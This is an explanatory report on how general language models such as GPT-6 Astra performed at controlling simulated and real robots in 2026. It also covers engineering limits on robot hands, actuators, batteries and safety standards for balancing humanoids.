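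For most of the past four years, language models only planned robots' actions. Google's SayCan, from 2022, could work out that cleaning up a spill starts with fetching a rag, but other software had to make the robot pick it up (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). In October 2025, *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) still described this division of labour as the state of the art and tested only planning.

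General language models were still very poor at controlling robots directly in July 2026. Berman and colleagues, who work with Anthropic, tested models from several companies on 40 simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. The models succeeded in 0% to 5.5% of attempts, although newer ones reached and grasped the right object more often.

### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

Two months later, GPT-6 Astra outscored every specialised model on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran it 50 times on each of the 42 tasks and compared the results with the 40 public entries on the leaderboard as of 10 September. Astra completed 22.5% of its attempts, compared with 19.3% for the best specialised entry, DM0.5.

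| Success rate | Generalisation | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | New instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30.5% | 4.0% | 8.3% | 38.7% | 31.0% | 22.5% |
| DM0.5 | 11.0% | 16.8% | 19.5% | 47.4% | 2.1% | 19.3% |
| GalaxeaVLA (G0.5) | 12.8% | 20.4% | 32.3% | 7.3% | 1.6% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

The averages are close, but the models did well on different tasks. Astra did about 15 times as well as DM0.5 on new instructions, where specialised models had almost always failed. It arranged blocks to solve an equation in 40% of attempts, which no specialised model ever did. But Astra often worked out the right action and lacked the precision to carry it out. It never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts. In a tile game, it chose the right tile but failed every attempt, while G0.5 completed 90%.

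The comparison isn't quite even, because the specialised models had RoboDojo's demonstrations to learn from, whereas Astra had none but received a written description of each task and its scoring stages. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the specialised models with that text. Both kinds of model remain far behind the human operators, who completed 76%.

Other language models scored much lower than Astra. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the same tools, completed under 1% of attempts, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-Flash under 2%. Specialised models were also improving quickly, since the best entry in early July had completed only about 9%. According to Williams, Astra had lost first place on the leaderboard by 1 October.

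On 340 matched attempts, Astra did worse when shown an example. It succeeded 22.9% of the time with no demonstration, 17.9% with images and gripper positions from a successful run, and 12.9% with a written account of a successful run. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions from the example that did not fit the new scene. But Nie and colleagues got almost perfect results from Astra with demonstrations on an easier benchmark, so the effect probably depends on how engineers present the example.

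Astra was better at correcting itself during an attempt. The team tested it under altered conditions on eight object-pickup scenes that Astra could already solve. It solved all eight with the camera images upside down, and three when every movement was off target by an average of 10 centimetres. It solved four with the directions of movement reversed. In one of these runs, Astra wrote a note that it had forward and backward the wrong way round.

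The team had to stop its tests on real arms after 33 recorded attempts because Astra repeatedly commanded movements that were unsafe or made no physical sense. Some of these movements damaged the equipment, but nobody was hurt. The tests can't be used to estimate a success rate, but they show that a model can lead a simulated benchmark and still be unfit to control a real robot without extra safeguards.

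### Success on real arms, given time

Jia and colleagues had much better results on real hardware, partly because they gave the model far more time and information. Each attempt could last two hours, and the agent could look again, measure depth, rewrite its code and retry. The table shows results for Astra, first with the original system and then with a faster version that carries out several movements before calling the model again. Times and costs are averages over successful attempts only, and the costs cover only the AI model.

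| Task | Original: successes | Time | Cost | Faster version: successes | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit eight parts into four pairs | 8 of 10 | 37 min | $16.62 | 5 of 5 | 8 min | $3.82 |
| Build a block pyramid | 10 of 10 | 22 min | $11.69 | 5 of 5 | 10 min | $4.19 |
| Build two towers | 10 of 10 | 21 min | $9.92 | 5 of 5 | 7 min | $2.82 |
| Build a six-block tower | 9 of 10 | 28 min | $14.93 | | | |
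| Turn six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 38 min | $21.07 | 5 of 5 | 17 min | $7.52 |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11 min | $8.24 | 4 of 5 | 4 min | $1.69 |
| Fold a towel in sequence | 5 of 5 | 51 min | $24.14 | | | |
| Fold both ends of a towel at once | 3 of 5 | 21 min | $7.46 | | | |

Even with ten successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 69%, at 95% confidence. The tests also used only one table and one type of arm. Still, nobody had trained Astra to do any of the tasks, and the objects started in random places in each attempt. The team left out ordinary pick-and-place jobs because they were too easy.

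Most of the advantage of Jia and colleagues' system came from observing the scene again during the task. They compared it with ASPIRE, in which Astra writes and refines a program in advance and then runs it unchanged. ASPIRE's pyramid program succeeded in all 25 simulated attempts but in only one of ten on the real robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a similar difference at Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. A conventional program that Astra wrote picked the named object from three and put it in the right container in 30% of attempts. When Astra controlled the movements directly, it succeeded in 90%, at about $5 an attempt.

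### Nine models on the same six tasks

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the pace of progress. Most of its authors work at Robocurve, which tests language models on robots. The title refers to an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods with more computing power eventually beat systems built on human expertise.

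The team tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a real two-armed robot. Some ran at several reasoning levels or service speeds, for 15 configurations in all. Each had 20 attempts at six RoboDojo tasks: stacking bowls, storing objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing up bottles.

A model could make at most 40 movements per attempt. Software limited how far an arm could travel in one movement, to prevent the kind of accident that had ended Zhang and colleagues' trials. Attempts earned partial credit. For example, putting one of three objects in the safe earned 25%, and putting in all three and closing the lid earned 100%.

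Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came 0.13 points behind. These averages mostly reflect partly completed attempts. The strongest models could usually identify the next step, but they ran out of movements or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as knocking the safe shut or squeezing a curved pen lid so that it shot out of reach.

When stacking bowls, the stronger models were better at telling whether the robot had a grip. The bowls were too wide for the gripper, so the robot had to pinch a thin rim. The gripper gave almost the same reading when it held the rim as when it had closed on nothing, so the only reliable check was to lift. The five stronger models lifted to check and stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts. The four weaker models often let go of bowls they were already holding, and none succeeded in more than 25%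 of attempts. In a separate task, no model stood up both bottles in any attempt, although the robot's limited reach made that task unusually awkward.

Speed and price varied even more than the scores. The last column shows the cost of running the model for an hour, which is the product of the two middle columns.

| Model and setting | Subtasks per hour | Cost per subtask | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
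| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort (July) | 12.4 | $2.36 | $29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 14.4 | $0.38 | $5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 31.5 | $1.67 | $53 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort, ultrafast service | 54.4 | $4.51 | $245 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 35.5 | $1.22 | $43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort, priority service | 7.1 | $0.97 | $7 |

A subtask is a small task, such as putting one object in a safe. The fastest setting took more than a minute per subtask, and the model with the best score took more than eight minutes. Argon sometimes left the arms stretched out for so long while computing the next movement that a motor overheated.

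### Testing the trend

Leet and colleagues estimate that the best score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026. They fitted a line to the logarithm of the scores of models that beat every earlier model. METR, which evaluates AI systems, uses the same approach to track their software skills.

The trend covers only four months and rests on very few points because it uses only record-setters. Argon counts as a record-setter because of a 0.13-point lead. When the team resampled the trials at random, Argon set a record in only 45% of the samples. The doubling time was about 53 days in those samples and about 42 days in the rest. Leaving out one record-setter at a time moved the estimate between 44 and 61 days. These checks support rapid improvement during the period but can't show whether it will last.

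The trend cannot continue for long, because scores cannot exceed 100% and one more doubling would take the record from 48.4% to about 97%. The doubling time is therefore of little use for estimating how long robots will take to become reliable, because that depends on progress over the last few percent.

GPT-6 Astra graded every attempt from the camera footage, including its own. Each attempt was scored by the highest stage it reached, even if the robot later undid the work. The paper reports no comparison with human graders, so the scores could be somewhat too high or too low. Favouritism seems unlikely to explain the main result, because models from two of OpenAI's competitors scored highest. Errors that were the same for every model would also distort the trend less than the scores themselves.

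A separate test with human labelling showed a similar pace of improvement. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, runs a benchmark called Ember-0 in which two-armed robots attempt 16 real tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% about two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. No model had done either before, despite 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt. Success at picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%.

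Odds are a better way to follow progress like this, because they have no ceiling:

odds = success rate ÷ failure rate

A 50% success rate gives odds of 1, and a 99% rate gives odds of 99. On Ember-0 the odds rose from 0.24 to 0.70, doubling about every 40 days. The machine-loading robot described earlier, which must fail no more than once a shift, needs a success rate of 99.87%, or odds of about 777. Reaching those odds would take ten more doublings, or about 13 months at the Ember-0 pace.

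The 13-month figure is unreliable as a forecast because it assumes that the pace of improvement between two models will continue through ten doublings, even though failures become harder to study as they become rarer. It also treats an average over 16 tasks as if it described one job. But it does show that anyone forecasting ten years or more now needs a reason to expect progress to slow sharply.

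*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, also uses odds. It combines many benchmarks into an index of each model's odds of beating π0, an early model from Physical Intelligence. The leading model's odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. General language models now hold the top two places. Playground projects that if the pace since September continues, the top model will complete about 90% of the hardest tasks in a major test on real robots within a year, taking minutes and costing about $12 per task. Playground sells evaluations and benefits from interest in the subject, but Ember-0 and the Robocurve tests show the same trend as its index.

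### Dishwashers and laundry

Language models' new robot-control skills are uneven across household tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in control of a simulated Unitree G1. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

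GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt.

The models got a dish into the dishwasher rack in five of their 90 combined attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. A dish has to go into a narrow slot at the right angle, and a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it, whereas an abacus bead slides along one rod and a piano key moves only down.

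The failure with laundry is surprising, given that GPT-6.2 Astra spread out a real T-shirt on Ember-0. Simulated cloth may behave differently from real cloth, and the humanoid's three-fingered hands are harder to control than simple grippers. The humanoid also had to carry the clothes to a machine and get them through its door. Success at one cloth task is evidently a poor predictor of success at another, so people considering a household robot would want to see it tested on their own chores.

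### Robots and software compared

Robot control is improving faster than computer work on the few measures that allow a comparison, but from a much lower starting point. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer's programs, rose from 65.7% to 72.6%, and the time per task fell from roughly 75 minutes to 40. Astra was therefore 1.9 times as fast as Sol on this test. On the Robocurve tasks, at the same reasoning effort and without the ultrafast service, Astra finished 2.5 times as many subtasks per hour as Sol.

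In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The same model completed 22.5% of its simulated attempts in RoboDojo, so it remains much better at mathematics than at controlling robots.

METR measures software progress by the length of task a model can complete, measured as the time a human expert needs. In 2025 METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Comparing this with Leet and colleagues' 54 days, which looks four times as fast, is misleading because a percentage score, unlike task length, can't keep doubling. METR's estimate also predates every model in the Robocurve tests.

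METR measures AI progress by how long the tasks AI can complete would take a skilled person. AI software now completes work that takes a skilled person days, while most of the robot tasks in these tests would take a person seconds or minutes. A report by the Chinese AI company SenseTime and its partners describes Astra putting a pen in a pen holder. The task took Astra more than four hours and cost $55, according to 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), a Chinese account of the industry's reaction.

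Playground argues that robot skill is now improving faster than coding. That is plausible for the past three months, but early gains in any field can look faster because a rise from 2% to 20% is a tenfold improvement, while a rise from 80% to 90% is barely noticeable.

### Will general models replace specialised ones?

Opinion in the industry is divided. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, said that the next major GPT model might solve robot intelligence outright. Zhu Zheng, a co-founder of the robotics company GigaAI, said that companies building specialised models might have only one or two years before language-model companies absorb their business. Jia Peng of Simplexity Robotics expected a productive robot to take three to five years. Their interests also differ. Unitree sells robot bodies and would gain if somebody else supplied good, inexpensive AI to control them. In an informal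 poll of more than 100 researchers at IROS, a large robotics conference, about a third thought robotics research was over, but the largest group saw language models as tools, according to 数智前线.

The case for general models is that their main strength, starting on a new task from a sentence without new training data for each job, is what a general-purpose robot needs most. They also improve whenever an AI company releases a better version, and robot companies don't pay for the training. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model might handle both the reasoning and the movements.

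Sceptics cite delay, cost and problems with physical contact. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is too slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Shen said it is also too large to run on the robot, so the robot would lose its controller if the internet connection failed.

Delay is the most serious of these, though its effect depends on the job. In a test by the chip maker Nvidia, Astra took an average of 18.6 seconds per response when it controlled a robot directly. XDOF measured 15 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 10.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the objects are standing still, the wait only makes the robot slow. If an object is moving, the robot's planned movement may be wrong before it starts, and in one RoboDojo attempt Astra missed an object on a conveyor for this reason. Direct control is far too slow for balancing. Berman and colleagues calculated that a legged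 robot needs about 83 commands a second, while language models without extended reasoning supplied 0.2 to 0.4.

A model can avoid the delay by writing a program that runs quickly on its own. In a piano test by Zhang and colleagues, Astra wrote code that sent commands to two robot hands every 0.05 seconds. The perfect conveyor score in Artificial Analysis' test came from a model that could practise and keep its code. But a program written in advance handles unexpected events poorly, as the ASPIRE and Toloka results show. Engineers must therefore choose how often the program should return control to the slow model.

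Faster models would solve only part of the problem. In one of Jia and colleagues' runs, the robot took 48.6 minutes to fit eight parts together. Reasoning took 68% of that time and movement 23.5%, so even with instant reasoning, the robot would have needed more than 11 minutes. The faster version of the system finished the same task in about eight minutes on average, mainly because it made fewer unnecessary movements and called the model less often.

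The lowest cost per subtask in the Robocurve tests fell from $2.36 to $0.38 in 55 days, but costs did not fall as quickly for the best combination of speed and skill. The cheapest model finished only about 14 subtasks an hour, and the fastest setting cost $245 an hour. Specialised models are cheaper to run. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) advertises a robot model from $3 an hour and says the model can control two-armed robots it has never seen, on tasks it was never shown. If that holds up outside the company's demonstrations, general models will lose part of their advantage in flexibility.

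The evidence on fine contact is changing fastest. In early September, Robocurve found that Astra could put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fit a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two. Playground's index showed no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds over the next three months. Researchers at Tsinghua University gave Astra a few demonstrations and pictures of the readings from touch sensors in the gripper. Its average success rate on a simulated set of contact tasks rose from 76.3% to 93.8%, and its success rate at pulling out a key rose from 30% to 90%, according to 数智前线. Poor contact seems to come more from a lack of the right information than from a fixed limit of language models.

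Combining general and specialised models already works better than the older method of giving each a separate job. In SenseTime's tests, a specialised model that only carried out Astra's instructions succeeded in 5.8% of attempts. When the specialised model proposed four possible movements and Astra checked them before the robot moved, the rate rose to 25.8%, with no new training. However, checking every movement is expensive, costing $17.72 per attempt in a similar Nvidia test. *Next-Manip* (2026) describes a cheaper method, where a small classifier calls the general model only when the specialised one needs help.

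Berman and colleagues had language models supervise MolmoAct, a specialised robot model, by approving or changing its movements. On familiar tasks, MolmoAct did worse under every one of them than it did alone. Claude Mythos Preview overruled it too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do, several language models succeeded some of the time, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share. A household robot would often need this kind of help with new tasks, unlike a factory robot that repeats one job.

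General models can also produce demonstrations and instructions for training smaller models that run locally. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), Jia and colleagues collected 5,658 successful simulated runs by Astra and trained Qwen3.6, a small open-weight model, on them. On tasks outside the training data, Qwen3.6's success rate on one simulated benchmark rose from 0.8% to 57.5%, compared with 70.6% for Astra. A robot company could use an expensive model to generate training data for a job and a cheaper one to do the job repeatedly, without a person steering the robot to record the data.

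## Engineering evidence on hands, joints, batteries and safety

Robot bodies have problems that better software can't fix, such as fraying finger cables and overheating motors. Hands are the weakest part. Makers rate the leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, which a warehouse robot would use up in one to two months. Balancing robots fall over when their power fails, and ISO is still drafting a safety standard for them. Batteries have become a much smaller obstacle in the past year. People steering ordinary robot arms can do far more with them than any software can, so for many tasks software still limits robots more than the body does.

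### Joints and grip strength

The consulting firm McKinsey counts roughly 20 to 27 degrees of freedom in a human hand. According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), robot hands on sale have 6 to 42, and the most advanced are settling at 20 to 22. However, makers count degrees of freedom differently. One common hand has 12 joints, but motors move only six of them independently.

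More joints help a robot hand grasp objects, up to a point. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom had a 15–38% higher average rate of stable grasps than hands with 6 to 15. Gains shrank beyond 23. Xiaomi's own hand has 21, so the finding favors its design.

Strength varies much more than the number of joints. Two fingertips that pinch an object from the sides hold it up by friction:

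heaviest weight held = 2 × friction coefficient × force of each fingertip

An adult can typically pinch with 50 to 80 newtons of force, enough to hold 5 to 8 kg if the friction coefficient is 0.5. The Sharpa Wave, a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom, exerts 20 newtons per fingertip, enough for about 2 kg at the same friction. BiDexHand, an academic design, can form all 33 grasps in a standard classification, but its average peak fingertip force is 2.14 newtons, enough for about 200 grams. Hands can carry more when the fingers wrap around a load or hook under it, and one maker rates its hand for 30 kg.

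### Touch

Brooks argued that nobody knows how to record touch, though touch sensors have improved quickly. Pei lists a fingertip with about 8.3 million sensing points, compared with 17,000 light-pressure sensors in a whole human hand. Xiaomi's hand has 1,500 sensing points, and Figure AI says its fingertips can detect a force of three grams.

Robots may need far less touch coverage than humans have. When researchers removed the least useful sensors from the Shadow Hand, a well-known research robot hand, it kept 93% of its performance with 21 sensors instead of 92. Touch still helps with fine work. In a task that required inserting several pins with sub-millimetre accuracy, a model trained on touch data from 13 kinds of sensor did 53% better than models without touch.

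Every maker's touch sensors differ, so recordings from one hand are hard to use on another. In one experiment, researchers trained a robot on touch data that people had recorded with gloves. Without a step that translated the glove's signals into the robot's, the average success rate dropped to 28%. The largest touch model in Pei's survey learned from about 3,000 hours of data across 21 sensors. People upload that many hours of video to Figure AI's Index in under two hours. Most tests of touch models use simple grippers or insertion tasks, so there is little evidence yet about hands with 20 joints.

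### Hours to failure

According to Pei, a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. The table converts several durability results into days of this work, assuming 9,000 grasps a day.

| Hand | Grasps or cycles | Days of warehouse work |
|---|---|---|
| Some popular hands, lifting 5 kg | Fail after about 50 | Less than 10 minutes |
| Antagonistic tendon hand (one finger) | 5,400, no failure | 0.6 |
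| ORCA | 10,000, no failure | 1.1 |
| Wuji Hand, maker's claim | Over 300,000 | 33 |
| Aero Hand Open | Over 400,000, no failure | 44 |
| Top of the range for leading products | 500,000 | 56 |
| Pei's target for industry | 1,000,000 | 111 |

These figures are not directly comparable because the loads differ. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) reports opening and closing its hand 1.2 times a second for more than 90 hours and concludes that cable wear was not a practical limit. That is true for a research laboratory, but the table shows that a warehouse would reach the same number of cycles in six weeks. *Design and Validation of an Antagonistic Tendon-Driven Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) describes a test that lasted only three hours.

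Load strongly affects how long a hand lasts. A standard rule for ball bearings is that their life falls with the cube of the load, so doubling the load cuts their life to an eighth. Other parts follow different rules, but a hand that survives 400,000 empty cycles might fail very early when it lifts heavy boxes. The 50-grasp failures come from integrators' reports. Pei warns that ratings can't predict replacement intervals unless the tests use matching loads and the same definition of failure.

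Different designs wear out in different ways. In a tendon-driven hand, motors in the forearm pull cables that run to the fingers, much as muscles do in a human arm. The cables rub against their guides wherever they bend:

tension at the finger = tension at the motor × e^(−μθ)

Here μ is the friction coefficient and θ is the total angle of the bends in radians. If μ is 0.15 and the bends add up to 180 degrees, only 62% of the tension reaches the finger. The friction wears the cable and its guides. Cables also stretch over time, so the same motor position produces a different finger position until someone retightens them. Tests in *CRAFT* (2026) showed that friction also helps by acting as a brake, so the motors need less torque to hold a weight still.

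Other hands have a motor for each joint, inside the finger or palm, and no cables. A high-end hand needs 16 to 20 of these motors, each 6 to 8 mm across. They turn fast but produce little torque, so tiny gears multiply it, and only a few teeth carry the load at any moment. Heat also limits these motors. Torque rises in proportion to current, but heat rises with the square of the current, so gripping twice as hard produces four times the heat. *Ruka-v2* (2026) found that the Wuji Hand overheated and had to reduce its power after about 40 minutes of continuous use.

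Wiring can also fail. Servo-driven hands often have exposed wires along the fingers, and *ISyHand* (2025) explains how one snagged wire can disable the whole circuit. When Figure AI tested its humanoids at a BMW factory, the forearm failed most often. Cables, motors and wiring for the hand are packed together there.

Robot hands can't heal minor damage overnight as human hands do, so engineers are making them easier to repair. ORCA's joints dislocate before they break, and Aero Hand Open's owners can print replacement parts from published files. Whether frequent replacement is acceptable depends on what a hand costs.

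Many companies avoid the problem by not using fingers. In *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?* (Tuddenham, 2026), Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics, says that customers care more about load and durability than about human-like dexterity. Agility's humanoid, Digit, has mostly used simple grippers, which work for rigid plastic bins with handles but not for tasks such as wiring or packing soft goods.

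### How joints trade force for sensitivity

An electric motor naturally turns fast with little force, while a knee or elbow has to turn slowly with a lot of it. A rotary actuator therefore combines a motor with a gearbox. If the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint, then, ignoring friction:

joint torque = N × motor torque

apparent inertia = N² × motor inertia

Suppose a motor produces 1 newton-metre and its spinning part has an inertia (resistance to changes in speed) of 0.0001 kg·m². With 10:1 gearing, the joint gets 10 newton-metres, and anyone pushing the hand at the end of a 30 cm forearm would feel the motor as an extra 110 grams. With 100:1 gearing, the joint gets 100 newton-metres, but the motor would feel like an extra 11 kg.

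That apparent weight is a serious drawback in a robot that touches things. A light bump barely moves the joint or changes the motor's current, so the robot has trouble detecting it. When a foot hits the floor, the fast-spinning motor has to stop too, and the gear teeth take the shock. Low gearing makes the joint easy to push from outside, a property called backdrivability, which can even replace touch sensors. Software in DexHand 021, a tendon hand, estimates contact forces to within 0.2 newtons from internal measurements.

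Low gearing makes motors produce more heat. If the motor in the example had to hold the same load at 10:1 instead of 100:1, it would need ten times the current and produce 100 times the heat. Designers use larger motors to reduce this, but larger motors are heavier. McKinsey notes that robot actuators still lag far behind muscle in speed of response and in force for their size. Rich Walker, a director of the hand maker Shadow Robot, told Tuddenham that actuators had seen little "radical change" in recent decades.

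Overheating can stop a whole robot. Researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University reported in 2025 that their humanoid's motors overheated after five to ten minutes, especially when it crouched, because holding a crouch takes constant torque. The analyst Reyk Knuhtsen, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), said the Unitree G1 once needed at least 30 minutes of rest after carrying a small box for five minutes, but now works for five to 15 minutes and rests for ten. It is therefore available for 33–60% of a shift at most. Unitree builds to a low price, and better-made humanoids may run cooler.

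Some joints use a linear actuator, which pushes and pulls like a muscle instead of turning. The motor spins a screw, and a nut moves along it:

force = 2π × efficiency × motor torque ÷ distance the nut moves per turn

A screw that advances 5 mm per turn at 80% efficiency converts 1 newton-metre of motor torque into about 1,000 newtons of force, enough to lift 100 kg. In an ordinary screw, the threads slide against those of the nut, which wastes energy and wears them down. A planetary roller screw has a ring of small threaded rollers between the screw and the nut. The rollers roll instead of sliding, and they spread the load over many lines of contact, so the screw can withstand repeated shocks such as footsteps. The threads need very precise grinding, which makes the part hard to produce in quantity.

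Motors also depend on strong magnets, because torque is proportional to the magnetic field times the current. A humanoid uses about 3.5 kg of neodymium magnets across more than 40 actuators, according to IIoT World. Cheap ferrite magnets have about a third of the field strength, so the same motor would need three times the current for the same torque and give off nine times the heat. Neodymium magnets weaken when hot, so makers add dysprosium or terbium, two scarce metals.

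### Batteries and shifts

Run time is battery capacity divided by average power draw. Unitree lists a 9 amp-hour battery and about two hours of run time for the G1. At a nominal 46.8 volts, the battery holds about 420 watt-hours, which implies an average draw of about 210 watts. An eight-hour shift would need four times the capacity. At a typical 200 watt-hours per kilogram, that would add about 6 kg to a robot that weighs about 35 kg, and the extra weight would increase the draw.

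According to McKinsey, most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while shifts last eight to 12 hours. Companies have found two ways around this without better battery chemistry. The Walker S2, from the Chinese company UBTECH, swaps its own battery, and Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, recharges very quickly.

Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and charges in nine, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). MHL News' *Humanoid Warehouse Robot* reported that Digit 5's 2025 predecessor could run for up to four hours, so Agility gave up run time for faster charging. That makes sense because the robot can work for more of each shift. The Chinese news report *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (智东西, 2026) puts the ratio of working to charging time at 10:1, up from 2:1, which means about seven and a quarter hours of work in an eight-hour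 shift instead of five hours and 20 minutes.

The charger has to supply about ten times the robot's average draw. If Digit 5 averages a kilowatt, which is only a guess, its charger needs 10 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Working 20 hours a day takes about 13 charges, or 4,000 over 300 days. Many lithium-ion cells lose a fifth of their capacity within 1,000 to 2,000 full charges, although some fast-charging types last much longer. Battery wear may therefore matter more than run time. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Agility planned to deliver the first units to customers in December 2026, so working more than 20 hours a day is still the company's target.

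### Stopping a robot that balances

When someone opens the gate of a robot cell, brakes lock the arm's joints, the power goes off, and the arm stays where it is. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, relies on this. It requires an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and a protective stop, which a safeguard such as the gate triggers. One part of the standard applies to the robot's maker and the other to whoever builds the cell. The 2025 edition also includes limits on force and pressure for robots that touch people, according to the website Humanoid Liability. The limit for steady force on the chest is 140 newtons.

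A humanoid on two legs stays up only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If they stop, a small lean grows quickly:

lean after t seconds = starting lean × cosh(t ÷ √(h ÷ g))

Here h is the height of the robot's centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If h is 0.9 metres, a lean of 1 cm becomes 10 cm in 0.9 seconds and 50 cm in 1.4 seconds. These times assume the legs stay stiff, and a robot with limp knees would collapse sooner. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg, about twice as much as the Digit that The Robot Report described in 2023. Lying still on someone's chest, it would press with up to 1,270 newtons, nine times the limit.

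A balancing robot has to reach a safe position before it cuts its power, because it would otherwise fall. Digit 5 uses sensors to detect people nearby, then stops or sits down. Sitting down requires working motors, sensors and computers, any of which might have failed. Velagapudi told Understanding AI about a fault that made several earlier Digits fall whenever they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching unplugged a cable, and standing up pushed the cable back in. The same fault could have made a robot fall while it was trying to sit down safely.

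Safe stopping also reduces working time. If a robot 1.8 metres tall takes two seconds to sit and a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second, the robot has to start sitting while the person is still five metres away, or it could fall on them. In a busy warehouse aisle, it would therefore spend much of the day seated instead of working.

Fencing the robots in avoids this but takes up a lot of space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said that nobody could put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needed a 10-by-20 enclosure. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, but earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about how safely the robots work among people. By the 3/*n* rule, even 65,000 hours among people without an injury could not rule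 out a rate as high as one injury every 22,000 hours, or about one in every 11 years of full-time work.

A wide wheeled base solves much of the problem because the robot stays upright without power, though it can't climb stairs. 1X, which makes a humanoid for homes, chose a light body with joints that give way on impact. The company still excluded families with young children from its first home tests.

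### The unfinished standard

No existing ISO standard fully covers a balancing robot in a factory, according to a page from BSI, Britain's standards body, proposing a new standard. ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

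The new standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. A Serbian register entry, ISS's *Robotics — Part 1*, listed it as a working draft in June 2025. By mid-2026 it had become a committee draft, which national experts review before a wider vote. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the drafting, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, which points to publication in mid-2028. Humanoid Liability estimates 2027.

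Even once published, the standard will cover only workplaces that keep the public out. ISO will write the rules for integrating these robots into a site as a separate second part. Homes fall under a different standard for service robots, whose revision is close to approval, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. China is working on its own rules, and a draft plan calls for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

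Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their enclosures within 18 months. Koetsier quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, who thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in collecting and learning from rare failures. iMerit sells data services for AI, so it would benefit if humanoid makers tried to catch up.

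### Hardware generations and model releases

Agility introduced Digit in 2020 and showed a redesigned version in March 2023, according to TechYes' *Agility robotics digit next gen bipedal bot*. Digit 5 followed three and a half years later, with smaller upgrades in between. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as the 2023 Digit and GPT-6 Astra in the same month as Digit 5. Since July 2026, OpenAI has released its strongest models about two months apart.

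Other humanoids have changed at different speeds. Figure AI introduced Figure 03 in October 2025, 14 months after Figure 02. Tesla's Optimus still has the body shown in late 2023, according to the blog The Mimic, and "Gen 3" refers to new hands with 22 degrees of freedom instead of 11. In January 2026, Musk predicted an "agonizingly slow" start to production (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*).

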